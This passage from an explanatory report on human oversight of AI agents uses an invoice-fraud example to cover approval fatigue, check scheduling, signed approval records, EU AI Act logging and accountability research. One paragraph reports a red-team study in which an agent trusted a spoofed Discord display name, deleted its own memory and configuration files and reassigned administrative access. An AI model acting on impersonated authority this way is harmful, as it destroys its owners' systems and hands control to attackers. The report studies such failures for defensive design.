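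A good automated check lowers $e$, because fewer of the remaining actions are wrong. A payment check as effective as the one in Anthropic's experiment would miss about 22 of the company's 200 wrong payments that year. A manager who caught 5% of those would stop about one, at a cost of roughly £25,000 in reviews and delays. The company would do better to save her time for payments where a phone call could reveal something new. Even so, Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their businesses run on.

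### When one more request makes the others worse

The rule so far treats each request separately. If habituation lowers the catch rate, each added request also makes the manager worse at reviewing the others.

Suppose the manager already reviews 40 payments a day, each with a 2% chance of being wrong and an average loss of £5,000 if it is. Those payments carry an expected loss of £4,000 a day (40 × 0.02 × £5,000). In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate fell by about 12 percentage points over 50 prompts, or roughly a quarter of a point per prompt. If the manager's catch rate fell as quickly, one extra request a day would cost the company about £10 a day in fraud she would otherwise have caught.

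The company now considers asking her to confirm one £900 customer refund a day as well. With a 2% chance of error and a 50% catch rate, the expected benefit is £9. Subtracting £2.48 for review and false rejections leaves £6.52, but the loss of attention costs £10, so the company would be £3.48 a day worse off. The quarter-point figure comes from programmers approving commands, so an accounts department would have to measure its own.

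Asking about fewer payments can therefore stop more fraud. Suppose 150 of the year's 200 wrong payments are among the 1,000 that go to new or changed accounts. If the manager reviews all 10,000 payments and catches 20% of the wrong ones, she stops 40. If she reviews only the 1,000 and catches 60% of the wrong ones, she stops 90, even though she never sees the other 50. She would need to catch only 27% of the wrong payments in the smaller group to match the 40 she stops by reviewing everything.

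This argument's weak point is its assumption that people review better when asked less often, which Yan's experiment doesn't support. Participants who saw ten prompts, seven of which were overreach, blocked slightly less overreach than those who saw all 18. A session of 18 prompts may be too short for people to habituate, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit over weeks of work. A company that cuts its requests should still measure whether the catch rate rises, because the manager may spend the saved time on something else.

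### When to check a longer task

When an agent carries out many steps, a user who checks only at the end may find that an early mistake has spoiled everything after it. But checking every step may take her as much effort as doing the work herself. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that chooses where to put the checks.

They first watched eight people use existing agents. When something had gone wrong, participants usually noticed that the result was off, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the work from that point. The model estimates how long all this takes. Suppose the user last verified step $i$ and will next check at step $j$. The expected time to finish the task from there is

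$$T_{i,j} = t + P\,V_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} q_m\left(F_m + C_m + A_m + V_{m-1}\right).$$

The user always spends time $t$ on the check. With probability $P$, every step since the last check is correct, and she needs only $V_j$, the shortest expected time to finish from step $j$. With probability $q_m$, the first mistake is at step $m$. She then spends $F_m$ finding it and $C_m$ explaining the correction, waits $A_m$ while the agent repeats the work, and continues from the last correct step.

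The probabilities come from the agent's accuracy at each step. If each step has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that ten in a row are all correct is about 35%. The software works backwards from the end of the task, calculating the best next check from each step.

A simplified example shows the model's trade-off. An agent performs 12 steps, and redoing a step takes 10 seconds. Each check takes the user 10 seconds, and inspecting a step to find a mistake takes her two seconds. She can check either once, at the end, or three times, after steps 4, 8 and 12.

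- **Mistake at step 2:** checking only at the end means redoing 11 steps, while the check at step 4 means redoing three. That saves 80 seconds, or 60 after allowing for the two additional checks.
- **Mistake at step 11:** the agent redoes two steps either way. The earlier checks save the user from inspecting eight steps, which is worth 16 seconds, but they cost 20, so she loses four.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model's schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents filling a shopping cart, editing images and playing a cooking game. Each person tried both the scheduled checks and a single check at the end, with a mistake planted at the same point in both. The scheduled checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. As the example suggests, they shortened it by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened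 it by 4.5% when it came late. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 (81%) said they preferred the scheduled checks.

The experiment measured time and preference, so it can't show whether the checks made anyone safer. Most participants agreed that the checks helped prevent harmful errors, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how many errors went uncaught under each schedule. Nearly every trial contained a mistake, which gave participants good reason to stay alert.

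The model assumes that the user always recognises a mistake when she checks, but in Zhou and colleagues' own preliminary study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. If the user approves a wrong step, the model treats everything up to that point as correct, and she won't look there again. More checks could then increase false confidence without finding the mistake.

Time is also a poor measure of the cost of a serious error. The model recommends fewer checks as an agent becomes more accurate, even if a rare mistake would send £18,400 to a fraudster. It assumes that the agent can redo the work, but the company can't reverse a payment if the bank won't return the money. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include money and risk, and consider mandatory checks for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's accuracy. For the invoice, this check would have to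 happen before the payment leaves the company's account.

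## Recording who confirmed

If a payment reaches a fraudster despite the confirmation step, the company will want to know who allowed it, but its software may record only one name, labelled "owner". That could be the clerk who started the AI system, the assistant who read the email, the manager who pressed "confirm" or the director whose budget the money came from. An investigator can't tell from the name alone which of them should have phoned the supplier.

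### Four roles behind one name

A record can keep these people apart by giving each role its own field:

| Role | Question | Example in a larger accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | Who started the AI system on this task? | The purchasing clerk who scheduled the weekly invoice run |
| Reviewer | Who examined the case? | The assistant who compared the email with the supplier's file |
| Approver | Who had authority to release the payment, and used it? | The accounts manager |
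| Answerable person | Who must explain the outcome and put it right? | The accounts manager or the finance director, depending on company policy |

In the company described so far, the accounts manager, as named owner, fills three of the four roles because she reviews the payment, approves it and answers for it. That is fine if the record shows it. But recording only one name is misleading when she approves a payment on an assistant's word. If the record names only her, a reader would probably think she read the fraudster's email, when she read only the assistant's note. If it names only the assistant, the company seems to have let a junior employee release £18,400.

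*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling AI agents while they run, requires software to record the person on whose behalf the agent acts, the service account that carries out the action, and the specific agent. When an agent makes a payment, the bank may see only the service account, under a name like "payments-service", so the company needs the other entries to trace the payment to a person. The specification has a separate entry for the approver.

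The company decides in a written policy who is responsible for the outcome, though a court may later disagree. A log can't establish this, and Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, likewise treats legal responsibility as a judgment separate from the records.

### What each kind of identity evidence proves

The approver's name is only as reliable as the evidence that she was the one who confirmed:

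| Evidence | What it proves | What may still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Typed name | Someone entered that name | Anyone with access to the form entered it |
| Shared login | Someone with access to the team's account confirmed | Any member of the team did it |
| Personal login | Someone used the manager's account | She left her computer unlocked or lent her password |
| Fresh login at the moment of confirmation | Someone had her login details at that moment | The software attached the login to a different payment |
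| Passkey signature on the payment's digest | Her device signed this exact payment | The screen showed a different payment, or someone else unlocked her phone |

A typed name is weak evidence of identity. Pollishetty recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study in which Shapira and colleagues spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in AI agents. Someone changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match that of an agent's owner and opened a private channel. The agent accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. In another case, two agents rightly distrusted an email supposedly from the owner, but then checked it by asking a Discord account that the attacker might also have controlled.

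A personal login is better, but an agent that works in the manager's browser may be logged in as her, so its clicks would appear in the log under her name. Asking for her password again when she confirms makes this less likely, as long as the agent can't read the password. It also stops a colleague who finds her computer unlocked from confirming as her. But the login and the payment are still separate events, and only the company's own log connects them.

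### How a passkey signs a payment

A passkey is a secret key on a person's device. Websites mostly use passkeys to log people in, through a standard called WebAuthn. Pollishetty's gateway uses the same standard to get a signature on a particular action:

1. The manager registers her phone. It creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the company the public one.
2. When a payment needs approval, the gateway computes its digest and sends the phone a challenge, a value that depends on the digest.
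3. The browser puts the challenge together with the web address that made the request.
4. The manager approves, and the phone uses its private key to sign some data of its own along with a hash of the browser's data.
5. The gateway checks the signature with the public key and checks that the challenge belongs to the stored payment.

The signature is

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_k\big(p \,\|\, H(b)\big),$$

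where $k$ is the private key, $p$ is the phone's data, $b$ is the browser's data, and $\|$ means "joined to". Since $b$ contains the challenge, and the challenge depends on the payment's digest, the signature is useless for an altered payment.

The pair of keys matters if the company has to convince an outsider that the manager approved. An earlier system by one of Pollishetty's co-authors protected its receipts with a single shared key. Anyone who can check a receipt with that key can also make one, so the manager could claim that the company had forged her approval. With a passkey, the company holds only the public key, so it can check her signature but can't create it.

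A company that expects a dispute with its bank or an employee probably needs a signature, which the trusted confirmation on the same computer did not produce. That is a reason to use the phone, even though it added no measurable protection in Pollishetty's experiments.

However, the phone signs the challenge without displaying it, so the manager sees only what the web page shows her. As with European bank payments, a tampered display could show her one account while she approved another, and the signature would still be valid. Pollishetty therefore distinguishes the claim that the manager's device signed this digest from the claim that she saw the payment. Anyone with the public key can verify the first, but the second also depends on the page displaying the payment correctly. Even if both claims are true, she may not have understood where the new account number came from.

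In October 2026, Pollishetty reported an audit of ten agent runtimes, the software that runs AI agents. Judging by their programming interfaces, the audit found that none produces an approval record a third party can verify. *Right to History* (2026) similarly criticizes LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, because its function for pausing an agent leaves no verifiable history.

### A complete record of one payment

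Suppose this time that the supplier really has changed banks, and the manager phones to check before she confirms. With invented details, the approval record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Pay £18,400 to the account ending 4471 for invoice 20718; full account number and digest stored | Gate |
| Initiator | P. Doyle, purchasing, who scheduled the weekly invoice run | Job scheduler |
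| AI recommendation | "Pay. The invoice matches the order." Confidence 97% | AI system |
| AI version | Invoice agent 3.2, with its model version and settings | Gate |
| Reason for asking | Rule 4: someone must confirm any payment to a new account | Gate |
| Evidence shown | Saved copy of the screen: Tuesday's email with the sender's address, 26 earlier payments to the account ending 9032, "No call to the supplier on record" | Approval application |
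| Reviewer | J. Whitlock, accounts manager | Approval application |
| Approver and authority | J. Whitlock, who may approve payments up to £25,000 | Staff directory |
| Answerable person | J. Whitlock, under version 7 of the payments policy | Staff directory |
| Decision | Confirmed without changes | Approval application |
| Stated reason | "Called the number on file at 10:38. Their finance office read out the new account number and it matched." | Manager |
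| Times | 24 September 2026: proposed 09:14, opened 10:31, confirmed 10:47; confirmation valid until 18:00 | Gate |
| Identity evidence | Passkey signature and the number of the key | Manager's phone |
| Outcome | Payment accepted at 10:47, with the bank's reference | Bank |

The AARM specification requires less information about the approval itself, only the approver's identity, the decision and the time. Its receipts also include the context the agent had accumulated, but the manager may have seen only part of it. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, asks whether, six months after a clinician overrode an AI system, a hospital could show what the clinician saw and which model version made the recommendation.

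The company should save the screen as it appears when the person confirms, because the company may not be able to rebuild it accurately later. A year later, the supplier's file might list a dozen payments to the account ending 4471, and an account that was new at the time of confirmation would look well established.

The manager's stated reason is only her account, but the company can compare it with its phone records, which would show whether anyone called the supplier at 10:38, though not what was said. A reason that matches a recorded call is better evidence of a check than a button press.

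Rejections need records too, and the AARM specification requires receipts for actions that the software denies or defers. If the company recorded only confirmations, it might never discover that the manager had rejected a payment twice before her deputy approved it.

Zhao warns that a minimal log can leave out the most important fact about an action. A draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, current in September 2026, lists seven minimum fields for an agent's audit records. The fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient, so a log that meets the minimum could record that an agent made a payment without showing which account received it.

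### Who wrote the record

An approval record is weak evidence if the agent under review wrote it. Zhao illustrates this with invented records from a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's policy requires an approved permission that names the recipient and the attachment and comes from a separate authorisation server.

For one email, the records from three systems match. The agent's log lists a permission, the server recorded the user approving it, and four seconds later the mail gateway recorded delivery of the same attachment to the same recipient. For another email, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat window, and the server has no matching permission. The user may have clicked "yes", but if the server's log is complete, the email still broke the policy and contradicts the firm's claim.

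One bad email contradicts the claim, but supporting it takes evidence about every email. A configuration file showing that the approval step was switched on is not enough, because it doesn't record what the agent sent. During a move to new storage, the server lost the hour of its log that covered a third email. Zhao calls the verdict on that email undecidable and would have the auditor name the missing record. A company that claims to review every payment to a new account should be ready for the same test.

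### Detecting altered and missing records

Software can make later changes to a log detectable by linking its records in a hash chain. If $r_i$ is the $i$th record, the software stores

$$d_i = H\big(r_i \,\|\, d_{i-1}\big).$$

Each digest depends on the one before it. If someone changes the account number in record 500, $d_{500}$ no longer matches, and neither does any later digest.

An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate all the digests. The company can make this detectable by regularly sending the latest digest to an outsider, such as its auditor. The administrator can't change the auditor's copy, so rewriting any record it covers would produce a mismatch. If the company sends a digest every night, though, someone could still rewrite that day's records before it is sent. The manager's passkey signature helps because the administrator can delete her approval but can't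 forge a different one.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes another protection, in which the agent signs a receipt for each action and a separate service that enforces the rules then countersigns it. Neither can later alter the receipt alone without invalidating a signature. *Mandato* (2026) proposes anchoring the chain in qualified trust services, which are EU-regulated providers of signatures and timestamps.

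None of this reveals a payment that never had a record. To find one, the company needs a list that neither the gate nor the agent writes, such as its bank statement. If the bank lists 1,000 payments to new accounts and the company finds matching approvals for 998, the other two either bypassed the gate or lost their records. Zhao also recommends looking for approvals without payments, which may point to a failed transfer or a bank account missing from the comparison. The two lists could still match perfectly if money left through an account that nobody checked.

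### Recording delegation

When the manager goes on holiday, her deputy should confirm payments with the deputy's own passkey. The company also needs to record who delegated the authority, which kinds of payment it covers, up to what amount, how long it lasts, and whether the deputy may pass it on. An investigator can then check whether the manager had the authority she delegated and whether a given payment fell within it.

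The manager can also give the software a standing permission. Under Pollishetty's test, every detail of a later action must match what the person approved, except for fields that the signed permission explicitly leaves open within a limit. The permission also needs an expiry date and a maximum number of uses. For example, the manager might sign a permission to pay the electricity supplier's existing account up to £2,000 at a time, at most 12 times before the end of the year. The software could then pay a £1,850 bill without further confirmation, but it would need her confirmation for a £2,100 bill or one with new bank details.

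The record of the £1,850 payment should point to the grant and leave the reviewer field empty, because nobody looked at that bill. If the software copied the manager's name into the field each time, the company would appear to have reviewed 12 bills when she had made one decision.

*Mandato* suggests that organisations will find signed grants easy to adopt because they already delegate authority by signing documents. Its author has so far only planned tests of the system.

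### A model from drug and device records

Companies that make drugs and medical devices have long had to prove who signed an electronic record. The US rule for this, known as 21 CFR Part 11, dates from 1997, and its current text is in the eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), the government's online edition of federal regulations. A signed record must show:

- the signer's printed name
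- the date and time of signing
- the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship.

The four meanings nearly match the four roles. "Authorship" fits poorly when an AI system has prepared the payment, so a company that adopted this scheme would need its own label for the person who started the system.

Part 11 also requires each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can remove it or copy it to another record by ordinary means. Each signature belongs to one person. The company must verify her identity before issuing it and may never reassign it. Unless the signature uses biometrics, she needs at least two components to sign, such as an identification code and a password. The company must also ensure that nobody else can use her signature unless at least two people collaborate, and a signer who lends a colleague her password counts as one of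 them.

The software must check that a signer has authority and keep a timestamped trail in which changes don't hide earlier entries. If the manager corrects her stated reason on Friday, the record should still contain what she wrote on Thursday. The company must also have written policies that hold people responsible for actions under their signatures. Under Part 11, these policies are meant to deter falsification, which is a different problem from careless review.

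A company should add requirements to this model before using it for AI recommendations. During one continuous session, a person must use all her signature components to sign the first record, but only one to sign each later record. An accounts manager could therefore approve 40 payments in a row with little more than her password. Part 11 also doesn't require the company to keep a copy of the evidence on her screen. This matters less for a laboratory report, which usually contains the results that the signer reviewed. The signed payment contains an account number, but the reason to doubt that number is in a separate email.

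### Two named people under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's most specific rules on naming reviewers cover remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement. The European Commission gives the example of a system that compares a face on CCTV with a database of pictures to identify the person. The Commission doesn't count a camera at a stadium entrance as remote if people have to step in front of it to get in.

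Article 14(5), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, bars an organisation from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate, it does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

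Article 12(3), on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires the system to be able to log at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include what each person saw, or when and why each one decided. A log could therefore name two people, as the Act requires, without showing whether the second checked the face separately or simply agreed with the first.

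For high-risk AI systems in general, Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26, as published on the European Commission's page, leaves the organisation free to arrange its own staff and doesn't require a named person to confirm every decision. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the supplier therefore designs a system that people can oversee, while the organisation using it organises the oversight. For example, the supplier of a face-matching system would build the log with space for two names, and its customer would have to find two competent people.

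These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment. An invoice system would probably not be on that list.

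Under the amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, the Act will cover a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### The privacy cost of naming reviewers

If a manager reviews 40 payments a day, her employer can also use the approval record to see when she starts work, how long she spends on each request, how often she disagrees with the AI system and when she is off sick. The record may contain other people's data too, such as the name of the supplier's clerk who answered the phone. A biometric log is more sensitive still, because it may include the face of someone the system wrongly matched.

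Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace. The 2026 amendment restates that EU data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act, so an employer that must keep logs can't use them however it likes.

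A company can limit the intrusion by collecting only what an investigation would need. A saved copy of the approval screen is useful evidence. A webcam recording of the manager would be far more intrusive and still wouldn't show what she understood. The company can also let investigators see her name after a bad payment while showing everyone else only department-wide figures.

Deleting old records is harder, because removing one from a hash chain breaks the chain. One solution is to store each record $r_i$ separately, with a long random number $x_i$, and put only $H(r_i \,\|\, x_i)$ in the chain. Without the random number, someone who knew the rest of the record could try each manager's name until the digest matched. When the retention period ends, the company deletes $x_i$ and all of $r_i$, including the manager's signature and key number. The chain still passes its checks, but the company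 can no longer prove who approved the payment, so it should consider likely disputes when setting the period.

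## Whether naming a person improves the review

A name in the approval record tells the company whom to question after a bad payment. Many people who favour naming someone also expect it to prevent bad payments, and their argument goes like this:

1. If the manager's name is on a payment, she expects to answer for it.
2. If she expects to answer for it, she checks it before confirming.
3. If she checks it, she finds out when it is wrong.

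The argument for naming a manager fails unless the name makes the manager expect to answer for their accuracy, that expectation makes them check more, and the extra checks find errors. Laboratory experiments give some support to the idea that people check more when they expect to answer for their accuracy, but there is much less evidence that a name creates that expectation. What a check can find depends on the information the manager can get.

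### Whether a name makes her expect questions

Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, break accountability into who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. A name in the record establishes only who must answer. If nobody has ever asked the manager about a payment she confirmed, she has little reason to expect that anyone will ask about the next one.

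An experiment on hiring software suggests that telling people they are responsible may not make them check the software's output more. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes this 2023 study, in which 93 participants assessed job applicants using a dashboard that gave each applicant a suitability score. Participants could open more detailed pages to verify the score. Some received general information, some were told about the system's errors, and others were told about their own responsibility. Those told about the errors checked more, but those told about their responsibility did not, which the researchers had not expected. Participants were split into six groups, so each group was small and the study could have missed a modest effect.

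Naming professionals may not make them feel more accountable than they already do. In Mosier and colleagues' study of cockpit pilots, trying to make some pilots more accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have led them to check, or conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back through the data, so it is weak evidence that a company can make reviewers more careful by making them feel accountable.

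### The simulator experiment on accountability

The best evidence that accountability leads to checking comes from *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000). Students flew the kind of simulated flight described earlier, with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. The researchers told some of them that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part they would have to justify.

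Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable for anything. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as keeping the target centred, did not bring the same improvement. It gave students a good reason to watch the target, but not to compare the aid's instructions with the gauges.

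This result is more encouraging than those from Skitka's tests of on-screen reminders and instructions to verify. It also suggests that a company could lose this benefit by holding the named person accountable for speed, as would happen if the accounts manager's name were on every payment but her boss only ever asked why the queue was so long. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* similarly argues that scarce time and productivity targets push people towards routinely accepting recommendations instead of scrutinising them.

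*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion. In it, 52 students had to identify enemies in a simulated combat task with the help of an automated aid. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable. Accountability may therefore help most when the machine is often wrong, whereas the invoice system is wrong only 2% of the time.

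Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation. He notes that the researcher was present as an authority figure in both, whereas an accounts manager usually confirms payments with no one watching. Nobody knows how long the effect of a warning about accountability lasts.

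Wilkins therefore ran a test without an authority figure in the room. Forty people played a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. He told half that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed significantly in the number of resources shared and in the separate scores of the player and the partner, but not in the combined score. They also did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was his measure of whether they felt accountable. He tested 11 outcomes on 40 people, so the three significant results need to be replicated.

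*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which may describe the same experiment, also reports that the accountable participants took more time. They may have been taking more care, but the game didn't require anyone to catch a wrong recommendation.

### No direct test of a recorded name

No published experiment with AI advice, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to isolate the effect of recording the reviewer's name. Such an experiment would give two groups of reviewers the same screen, workload and wrong recommendations, and vary only whether the record named the individual or just their department, such as "Accounts". Existing studies test either a stronger measure, such as making reviewers expect an interview, or a different kind of measure.

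*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that badly aligned incentives are a systemic cause of overreliance on AI advice, and compares ways of correcting them. Paying a manager for careful decisions might make her check the AI's advice more, but that effect would come from the payment rather than from naming her.

The accountability experiments probably overstate the benefit of naming a person, because being told that an interviewer is waiting next door is a much stronger reminder of accountability than having one's login copied into a log. A company could better match the experiments by asking the manager about some of her decisions, including ones that turned out well.

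### When accountability improves thinking

Skitka and colleagues' result is one of the favourable ones in a mixed literature. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment and that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted" ones do. He and Jennifer Lerner had set out the conditions in a 1999 review of the research. Here is how they might apply to the supplier's new bank account:

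| Condition | What it would mean for the manager |
|---|---|
| She knows in advance | The company tells her, before she looks at the payment, that someone may ask her to explain it |
| She does not know the audience's views | She cannot guess whether the person asking would have paid |
| The audience cares about accuracy and process | The person will ask how she established who owns the account |
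| The audience is informed and has a legitimate reason to ask | The person is an auditor who understands payment fraud, not a director looking for someone to blame |

It matters when a reviewer learns that her decision will be audited. If she first hears about the audit after confirming a payment, she will probably look for reasons why paying was sensible. Tetlock and Mellers cite research in which accountability made people more defensive and more committed to a course of action that was already failing.

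The audience's views matter because thinking is hard work. If the manager knows that her director likes the AI system and wants suppliers paid quickly, the easiest way to satisfy him is to confirm. If she doesn't know what he thinks, she has to anticipate objections from both sides, including that she never phoned the supplier. Wilkins points out that people at work usually know their audience, which makes it hard to keep the audience's views unknown. An auditor from outside the department would come closer to meeting this condition than the manager's own boss.

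Process accountability means judging how someone reached a decision, while outcome accountability means judging how it turned out. Outcomes are a poor guide to the accounts manager's work. Since 98% of payments are correct, she could confirm 30 in a row without looking and have about a 55% chance of making no mistakes. An employer who judged only outcomes would then praise her, and might punish a colleague who tried to phone the supplier but reached an accomplice of the fraudster.

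But process accountability can become a ritual. Tetlock and Mellers describe the worry that people will work on convincing superiors that they are rigorous rather than on solving the problem. The manager might learn that auditors like to see "called supplier" and write it even when nobody answered the call.

A ten-month forecasting tournament also complicates the case for process accountability. Its organisers randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different forms of accountability. Those who answered for outcomes forecast more accurately than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. Forecasters find out how each question ended, so they can learn from outcomes. The accounts manager has less to learn from because she seldom sees a fraud and may not hear about it for months. A company could ask her how she checked a sample of payments and still tell her promptly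 whenever any payment goes wrong.

### Whether checking finds the error

In the hiring experiment, participants who verified more also chose more suitable applicants. This correlation could partly reflect the ability of the people who verified, but it fits the simulator results. In both cases, participants could easily find the correct information, either on the same screen or on a page they could open.

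A manager can check carefully and still miss fraud if she rereads the fraudster's email instead of phoning the supplier. Accountability might motivate her to investigate, but she also needs useful information on the approval screen and in the supplier's file.

More rejections do not prove better checking, either. Tetlock and Mellers explain this with signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from the amount of evidence they require before acting. They give the example of three equally skilled analysts looking for countries that are secretly building nuclear weapons. Some countries look ambiguous however much pressure the analysts are under. The pressure only changes whether an analyst would rather raise a false alarm or miss a real weapons program.

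The same model applies to the payments. Suppose each payment gives the manager an impression of how suspicious it is, expressed as a number. For correct payments, these numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For wrong payments, the mean is $d$, so a larger $d$ means that she can tell them apart better. If she stops every payment above a threshold $k$, then

$$c = 1 - \Phi(k - d), \qquad f = 1 - \Phi(k),$$

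where $c$ is the catch rate, $f$ is the false rejection rate and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. The table shows two ways in which naming her could change the results for the company's 10,000 payments:

| | $d$ | $k$ | Wrong payments stopped (of 200) | Correct payments stopped (of 9,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before naming | 1.5 | 1.64 | 88 | 490 |
| Named, and more nervous | 1.5 | 0.84 | 149 | 1,960 |
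| Named, and better informed | 2.5 | 1.64 | 161 | 490 |

The two named managers stop almost the same number of frauds, but the nervous one has learned nothing about the payments and holds up four times as many legitimate ones. A company may be able to tolerate those delays, but a reviewer's caution may do much more harm to a loan applicant or a patient.

### Choosing the decision that is easiest to defend

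A named person can also protect herself by agreeing with the system. If she confirms a bad payment, she can say that the system recommended it with 97% confidence, whereas rejecting a good one means explaining why she overruled the system. Researchers call a choice defensive when someone makes it because it will be easy to justify, even though she believes another option is better.

The incentive is easy to write down. Let $p$ be the manager's estimate of the chance that the payment is wrong. Let $B_c$ be the blame she expects for confirming a wrong payment and $B_r$ the blame for rejecting a correct one. If she wants to minimise her expected blame, she rejects the payment only when

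$$p\,B_c > (1-p)\,B_r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{B_r}{B_r + B_c}.$$

Suppose the manager's colleagues would blame her four times as much for wrongly overruling the system as for wrongly following it. She would then confirm any payment unless she was more than 80% sure that it was wrong, so she could think a payment was probably fraudulent and still find it safer to confirm. The company would lose £18,400 by paying the fraudster and £20 by holding up a genuine supplier. If she weighed those costs instead of the blame, she would reject any payment with more than about a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent. If the director would dismiss her for a single fraud but never notice late payments, she would reject nearly everything by the same calculation.

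Observers seem to judge people partly by whether they took advice. In the experiment behind *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), evaluators could punish people who had behaved selfishly. They punished more leniently when the person had followed advice to be selfish, and more harshly when the person had ignored advice to be generous. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no difference to the punishment. The experiment tested selfishness rather than mistakes such as paying the wrong account, but the results suggest that a manager who expects less blame for following an AI's recommendation may be right.

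Accounting researchers Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers may rely on an algorithm because they expect the people they answer to will value its advice. Accountability often increases effort, but trying to anticipate what those people want can lead to worse decisions.

An older experiment shows that professionals can react this way too. *Do the Right Thing* reports on staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what was socially acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate information. In a firm that has just spent a lot of money on an AI system, agreeing with the system may be the socially acceptable answer.

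### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In other cases, people sign without a review because their job leaves them no time for one. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had signed off on claim denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. According to the internal documents it described, they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

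Cigna's software, PxDx, compared the code for a test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and picked out the claims that did not match. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds, and the doctors' signatures were supposed to meet that requirement.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting technology that used no AI and sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that most of the claims it handled were paid automatically. Cigna also said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment, but a denied claim could still leave the patient with the bill.

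Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. The judge considered whether the allegations would be enough for a case if true, but did not decide whether they were true.

If ProPublica's account is right, the arrangement had nearly everything that supporters of naming ask for. The reviewers were qualified doctors, the company recorded their names, and the denials needed their signatures. The average of 1.2 seconds per case is too short to read a medical file, though it was calculated over batches, so a doctor may have looked at a batch as a whole. The case shows that named professionals can sign with almost no review when the company's process makes signing in bulk the normal way to work, but it doesn't show whether anonymous reviewers would have done worse.

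### The moral crumple zone

Naming a person can determine who takes the blame even if it doesn't improve the review. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it.

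Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the idea to the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software did not classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was not watching the road. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment.

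Htin argues that the driver's inattention was a predictable result of asking someone to watch a mostly reliable machine. She was still distracted when she was supposed to be watching, so she deserved some of the blame. The objection is that blame fell mainly on her and much less on the people who had designed her job.

Htin describes a similar bind for social workers who use predictive software in child welfare. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child comes to harm, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. In the formula above, both $B_r$ and $B_c$ are large, so neither choice protects the social worker from blame.

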